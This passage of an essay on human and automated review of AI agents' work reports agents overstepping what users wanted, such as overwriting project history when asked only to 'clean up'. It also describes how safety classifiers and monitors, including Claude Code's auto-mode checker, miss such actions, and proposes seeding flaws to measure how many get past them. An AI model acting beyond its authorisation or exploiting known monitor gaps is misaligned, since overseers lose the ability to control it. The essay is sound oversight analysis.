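Automated checking can reduce the number of requests much further. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code goes ahead with actions that only read files, edits inside the project (which the user can review and undo), and actions the user has specifically allowed. A separate AI model checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside websites. It sees the user's instructions and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence it. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. The user gets control back after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

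The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the employee wanted. The quick first of its two stages would have missed 6.6% of these cases on its own, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. By using both stages, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

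In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of changes doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user could say in seconds whether she meant to allow that, so it's a good question to refer to her.

Meta applies similar sorting to code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. Most types of change must pass fixed eligibility rules, a statistical check of their risk of causing an incident, and a review by an AI model. Changes that fail any of these checks go to a person.

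The changes this system reviewed were a third as likely as other changes to be reversed later by engineers, and a fiftieth as likely to cause an incident. But Meta had selected them for being low-risk, so we would expect much lower rates even if the review added nothing. A more informative result is that Meta saw no decline in safety when it relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. This evidence is also limited, because Meta reported no statistical test of the effect and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

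### What to sort by

A company needs criteria that it can apply before anyone reads the draft. Reversibility is the easiest to justify. If an action is easy to undo, the company can often let it go ahead and correct it later. Some of Meta's automated changes wait for a set period, then go ahead unless a person rejects them. But someone has to notice a mistake before they can undo it, and nobody noticed the reversed cap for eight months.

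The stakes are the harm a missed error would cause, and a contract's price is a poor guide to that harm. An error in an order for a cheap part can stop a production line, which an error in an expensive order of office furniture probably can't do.

Drafts that leave the organisation also deserve more attention. A manager can correct a mistaken internal memo by sending another one. But once a contract, court filing or medical message reaches someone outside, they may act on it, and the law often protects them if they do.

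The error rate should be measured separately for each type of work, since an agent that drafts excellent purchase orders may draft bad liability clauses. Meta keeps a separate record for each set of instructions that its coding agent follows. A set qualifies for automatic approval if it has gone 60 days without an incident, has had few reversals or rejections, and has enough completed changes to make the record meaningful. Risk scores can also sort individual changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

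Lijo's checking model combines these criteria in a formula for the average time saved by the first minute of checking, q(c − R)/κ minutes. The harm from a missed error (c) is greater when an action is hard to undo or reaches outsiders. The formula also includes how long the reviewer needs to find an error (κ), which lists of risk criteria tend to leave out.

### Four hundred drafts a week

Suppose the machinery company's agents produce 400 drafts a week and one full-time reviewer has 2,400 minutes to check them. Repairing an error takes 10 minutes. The table compares giving every draft six minutes with sorting the drafts first.

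| | High-stakes | Medium | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts per week | 20 | 80 | 300 |
| Drafts with an error (q) | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Average time to find an error (κ) | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cost of a missed error (c) | 60,000 minutes | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Saved by the first minute of checking | 90 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Go out wrong after six minutes each | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.15% |
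| Time per draft after sorting | 90 minutes | 6 minutes | None, except for sample audits |
| Go out wrong after sorting | 0.03% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

If the reviewer spends six minutes on a high-stakes draft, she has a 26% chance of catching an error, and a seriously wrong draft goes out about once every two weeks. If she spends 90 minutes, she catches 99% of the errors, and a seriously wrong draft goes out about once every three years. The high-stakes and medium drafts together take 2,280 minutes, which leaves 120 minutes for auditing a sample of the routine ones.

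Sorting lets more errors through, an average of 2.2 wrong drafts a week instead of 1.6, because nobody reads most of the routine drafts. But the expected time lost to missed errors falls from about 27,400 minutes a week to about 1,700. A company that judged its reviewer only by the number of mistakes would wrongly conclude that sorting had made things worse.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer can read closely for thirty hours a week without tiring, which few people can do. It also assumes that the software sorts every draft correctly. If it puts one high-stakes draft a week in the routine pile, the expected total rises by almost 1,800 minutes, roughly doubling. Drafts that are hard to classify should therefore go in the higher category.

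### How many audits before checking can stop?

The company also has to know that its routine drafts really have a low error rate. If a reviewer audits k drafts and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For routine drafts, where the break-even error rate is again about 0.85%, this gives the 352 clean audits that Lijo calculated, or roughly 3 divided by the target rate. If an audit takes 15 minutes, she can do eight a week in the 120 minutes she has left, so all 352 would take 44 weeks. The company would do better to do most of these audits before it stops checking.

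A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 17% chance of getting 352 drafts in a row right. If one of those drafts has an error, the number of audits needed rises to about 560. A new version of the agent may also make different mistakes, in which case the old audits are weak evidence of its reliability.

For the high-stakes drafts, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.03%. To show that the agent's error rate is that low, the reviewer would need to audit some 9,000 drafts without finding an error, which would take more than eight years at twenty drafts a week. Even with an excellent agent, the company could be unable to prove that its most important contracts don't need a human reader.

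### The case for keeping the person

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people need to be able to intervene while a flexible agent works, because nobody can test it on everything it might do and checking only its finished output misses errors. But the more an agent does, the less practice people get at the work they are supposed to judge. Mitchell et al. cite Bainbridge, who in 1983 called this an irony of automation because it leaves operators least prepared to take over when they are most needed.

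A serious objection to sending people only the hardest cases is that a reviewer who never sees an ordinary contract may gradually forget what one looks like. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from older kinds of automation, and studies of AI agents are only beginning, so it is hard to say how quickly this would happen. The risk is another reason to keep auditing routine drafts, and perhaps to have reviewers write a few themselves.

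The law also requires a person to make some decisions whatever the calculation suggests, such as refusals of medical care in California. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, although an amendment has postponed those duties until at least December 2027. Such oversight means people can monitor and override a system, but they don't necessarily have to approve each output.

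A reviewer who is legally required to decide each case personally still has only 2,400 minutes. Spending six minutes on each of the 300 routine drafts would take 1,800 of them, and the medium-stakes drafts would take another 480. Unless the company hired a second reviewer, the high-stakes drafts would be back to six minutes each.

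## What should the approver see, do and record?

Suppose the machinery company now sorts its drafts, and its agent reverses the liability cap in another supplier contract. The contract goes into the high-stakes group, so the purchasing manager has 90 minutes to review it instead of six. How much the extra time helps depends on what the company shows her and what it asks her to do before she can approve.

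### On the screen

A comparison with the template that marks every added and deleted word is probably the most useful thing to show her. In a 6,000-word contract, she then has perhaps a dozen changes to check, most of them names, prices and dates, and the swapped "Supplier" and "Customer" stand out. A clause missing from the draft also shows up, as struck-out text.

An ordinary comparison program should do this job. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, cites a 2025 test in which language models were bad at identifying what someone had removed from a document, even when given both versions. Newer models may well be better, but a comparison program finds every deletion and costs almost nothing.

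Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether template comparisons help people catch errors in AI-drafted contracts. The closest evidence is *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation of food assistance payments in the United States. Sending staff to search the riskiest cases for errors cost about seven times as much as a combined method, in which AI also pointed them to specific discrepancies. But much of this advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions that searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there, while checking a flagged discrepancy takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. The combined method stayed cheaper across a wide range of assumptions, but no real staff took part.

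A comparison shows that two words have changed places but not what that could cost, so the screen should also state the effect in plain words: "If the supplier's parts are faulty, it owes us at most $50,000. The template sets no such limit." This matters even more for coding agents, whose prompts often show a command without its effect. The permission tool from Li and colleagues states which files and recipients a request covers. Of their 16 participants, 15 preferred it, but that doesn't show they would catch more bad requests with it.

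The drafting agent shouldn't write the plain-words summary, because it might describe the intended cap instead of the one in the draft. A second model that sees only the draft and the template is a safer choice, although it can also be wrong.

Each price, quantity and delivery date should appear next to the passage it came from, such as the email in which the supplier quoted the price. A link alone is weaker because a reviewer may confirm that the source exists without checking what it says. But having the source at hand doesn't make a reviewer reliable. Clinicians in the *CARE* experiment had the source document beside them and still missed about half of the omissions.

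Those clinicians found more omissions when software pointed to possible ones, which is the best evidence for having the agent list what it was unsure of or left out. But the manager may read only the items on the list, and no list can include a promise that the supplier made by phone and nobody wrote down. A long list also creates legal risk, because ignoring a specific and reliable warning can look like wilful blindness. The company should keep the list short enough for her to deal with every item.

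Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clearer whether an action can be undone. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of damage by coding agents. Of those where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss and only 31% were easy to repair. Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the user could still have rejected the changes, but the tests don't show whether a real user would have.

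The company could also hold approved contracts for a day before sending them, much as Meta delays some automated code changes. The manager could then withdraw a contract without consequences, but she would do so only if something made her look at it again.

### Before she can approve

Designers can also add steps, called cognitive forcing functions, that make it harder to approve without thinking. Doctors and pilots used versions of these, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before AI. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and made others wait for it or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation.

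*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that most reduce over-reliance are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias. Perhaps completing an extra step makes people feel they have already been careful.

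Before the contract opens, the software could ask the manager whose liability it should cap, so that she forms her own view first. If she answers from memory that it should be her own company's, and the draft caps the supplier's, the software would warn her. She would then catch the error even if she would have missed it when reading the clause. This differs from the experiments, which tested whether people reason better, and it works only if the software correctly identifies whose liability the draft caps.

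Another option is to ask her a question that she can answer only by reading the draft, such as "What is the most the supplier would owe us for a faulty batch?" The answer, $50,000, ought to surprise her. The question should rotate among the clauses that could do the most harm, because if it is the same every time, she will soon type the usual answer without looking. She could also paste the contract into a chatbot and copy the answer, which the company can discourage but not easily prevent.

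Checking a random sample of claims is less useful for a single contract. Suppose a draft makes 40 factual claims and the manager checks eight of them. If one claim is wrong, she has a 20% chance of finding it. If four are wrong, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37),

or about 61%. Sampling therefore exposes a badly researched draft but usually misses a single mistake. The software should choose the claims, because a busy reviewer would tend to pick the ones that are easy to check.

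A question that takes two minutes to answer would add 40 minutes a week for the company's 20 high-stakes drafts, but ten hours for the 300 routine ones. People also look for ways around steps that annoy them. Both are good reasons to require such questions only for drafts where a mistake would be serious.

### A second reviewer

The company could ask a colleague to check the contract too. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

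m² + ρm(1 − m).

Suppose two reviewers each miss half of the errors. If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), a quarter of the errors get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, 37.5% do. If they always miss the same errors (ρ = 1), half do, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two people who learned the job from the same manual and read the same AI summary are unlikely to miss errors independently.

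Reviewers who rely on each other also check less, which raises m. If the manager alone would miss 40% of errors, but she and her colleague each relax and miss 65%, then 42% get past both even if their misses are independent, which is slightly worse than if she had reviewed carefully alone. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* relied on one another in this way. In a 2000 experiment on simulated flights, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that an automated aid hadn't flagged, and to follow its wrong instructions.

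An AI reviewer doesn't check less carefully because someone else is also checking, but AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems, some of them versions of the same model. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. If their misses had been independent, all 11 systems would have missed only about one error in 6,500, but they all missed seven of the 100, and those seven were all omissions.

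Running the same model three times found nothing new, but combining different models helped a lot. So a company that wants an AI reviewer should choose a different model from the one that wrote the draft, and keep using the template comparison to catch omissions. It should also allow time to read the reviewer's comments, because the best system made 512 on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. The tests date from March and June 2026, so newer models probably catch more.

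The manager should answer her own question about the contract before she sees what the AI or her colleague concluded, because seeing a clean AI report first gives her less reason to check for herself.

### Measuring the miss rate with seeded errors

The company can't tell whether any of these measures work unless it puts known errors in the queue. Airport security has faced the same problem for decades, because a screener may go years without seeing a real bomb. In a method called threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. The machine then displays a message that the weapon wasn't real or, if the screener didn't report it, that she missed it.

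*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers. A company would plant flaws across its agents' work, such as a code change that hides a way in for attackers, and count how many get past the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The machinery company should likewise plant its errors before the software sorts the drafts, because otherwise it would never learn about the dangerous contracts that the software classifies as routine.

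Good seeded errors take some work to make. Litvak's first set was too easy, and the harder set included deletions as well as alterations. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the AI reviewers received a clean copy of each paper and three copies with four errors each, from subtle to blatant. The clean copies show how often a reviewer raises a false alarm. Someone also has to confirm that each planted error is an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) had people compare an original research design with an altered one and choose the sounder. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judged whether it was fair and consequential. A lawyer at the machinery company could do the same with pairs of clauses.

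Suppose the manager catches 6 of 20 seeded errors. She missed 14, so her measured miss rate is 70%, but with only 20 errors, luck plays a large part. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% confidence interval for a measured rate p from n errors, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this is (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or 48% to 85%. She may be missing anywhere from about half of the errors to more than four in five. The company couldn't confidently say she is worse than a colleague who caught 10 of 20.

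Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would require roughly 80 seeded errors, which would take a year and a half at one a week. It makes more sense to combine the results of several approvers and use them to judge the process. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger gave similar advice about airport screeners in 2005, when they recommended combining large amounts of data and using a large, representative library of threats.

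People catch a larger share of common targets than rare ones, so seeding errors also makes approvers more alert. This is a benefit, but an approver who sees a planted error every week may be better at catching those than a real error that appears once a year, so the measured miss rate could be too low for the rarest errors.

The fictional weapon is harmless because it exists only on the screen, but a contract with a planted error could reach a supplier. The safest method is to plant errors in disguised copies of old contracts, so that no real deal depends on the decision, and to give the copies numbers that the sending system rejects. The software should reveal the error as soon as the manager decides.

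The company can also calculate a fingerprint for each approved contract, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The sending system would release a document only if its fingerprint matched that of an approved clean version. If the company instead plants an error in a live contract, the manager must review the clean version afterwards, since she has never approved that text. These are ordinary engineering precautions, but nobody seems to have tested them on contracts.

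### The approval record

The approval record should also include the fingerprint, because the agent could change the draft after the manager approves it. The record should contain her name, the times she opened and approved the contract, the clauses she opened, the warnings she saw, her answer to the question and any changes she made. Her memory is a poor substitute for this record. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of developers reviewing AI-written code that found a gap between how they intended to review it and what they did.

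If someone later accuses the manager of carelessness, a record that she spent 70 minutes on the contract, opened the liability clause and corrected two dates is good evidence that she did her job. If the record instead shows that she approved it in two seconds, long enough to read about eight words, the company could hardly argue that she had reviewed it.

A record of two seconds rules out reading, but a record of 70 minutes is less conclusive because it may include a break. If the company sets a minimum time, people will leave the window open while they do something else, and the recorded times will prove very little. Her answers and corrections are better evidence, though an approver can correct a date and still miss the reversed cap.

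Detailed records give a company proof when its approvers were careful, and regulators expect a record for some decisions about people. A company might still be tempted to keep none, because the records could also be used against it.

### What European and British regulators expect

Rules on human review apply to decisions about people and to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, so they mostly don't cover a contract between two companies. But they give the most detailed official description of a real review. The machinery company would also have to consider them if it used AI to score job applicants in Europe.

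Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the European regulators' 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". So if a recruiter clicks "reject" for every candidate the system scores low, those decisions still fall under Article 22.

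Penalties for unlawful automated decisions can be large. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. The regulator found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on how much human review would have been enough.

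The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions about people automatically if they provide safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Decisions with "meaningful human involvement" fall outside these rules. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards then don't apply, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A company therefore has a reason to call its reviews meaningful, and its approval log may be the best evidence of whether they are.

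In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the British data protection regulator, says the reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. She should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot-checks. The organisation should also record how she was involved.

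The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this standard to recruitment. In its case study, software marks applicants green, amber or red, and a manager studies the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and had been trained to review everyone.

An employer can accept that its rejections are automated and provide the safeguards instead. One safeguard is human intervention, which means reviewing a decision afterwards for someone who asks. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this from human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making the decision. For a company with thousands of applicants, a proper review for those who ask may be more honest than a glance at every application.

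This guidance isn't final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account.

The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual review. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

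For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the user from acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate checks matter because a second person who merely trusts the first adds little. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police and border authorities.

Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause this bias. The experiment with two-person crews supports this criticism. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to mention. The purchasing manager also had only six minutes for each contract, and a warning about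 automation bias wouldn't have changed that.

### A checklist for approvals

"Tested" means that researchers have tried the measure or something close to it, though rarely on contracts.

| Measure | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Mark every change from a trusted template | Untested |
| State the effect in plain words | Untested for catching errors |
| Show the source passage beside each factual claim | Untested on its own |
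| List the AI's doubts and possible omissions | Tested: helped three clinicians find omissions |
| Hold changes until a person accepts them | Tested with coding agents, but not for whether people then reject bad changes |
| Have the approver form a view before seeing the AI's | Tested: mixed results, and people often find it annoying |
| Ask a question that requires reading the riskiest clause | Untested on contracts |
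| Check a random sample of claims | Untested; by calculation, weak at finding a single error |
| Add a second human reviewer | Tested: no benefit for two-person crews using an automated aid |
| Add AI reviewers built on different models | Tested: caught more planted errors, with false alarms unmeasured |
| Plant seeded errors and tell approvers what they missed | Tested: programmers improved after feedback, perhaps through practice |
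| Record the version, time, answers and changes | Untested as a way to reduce errors |
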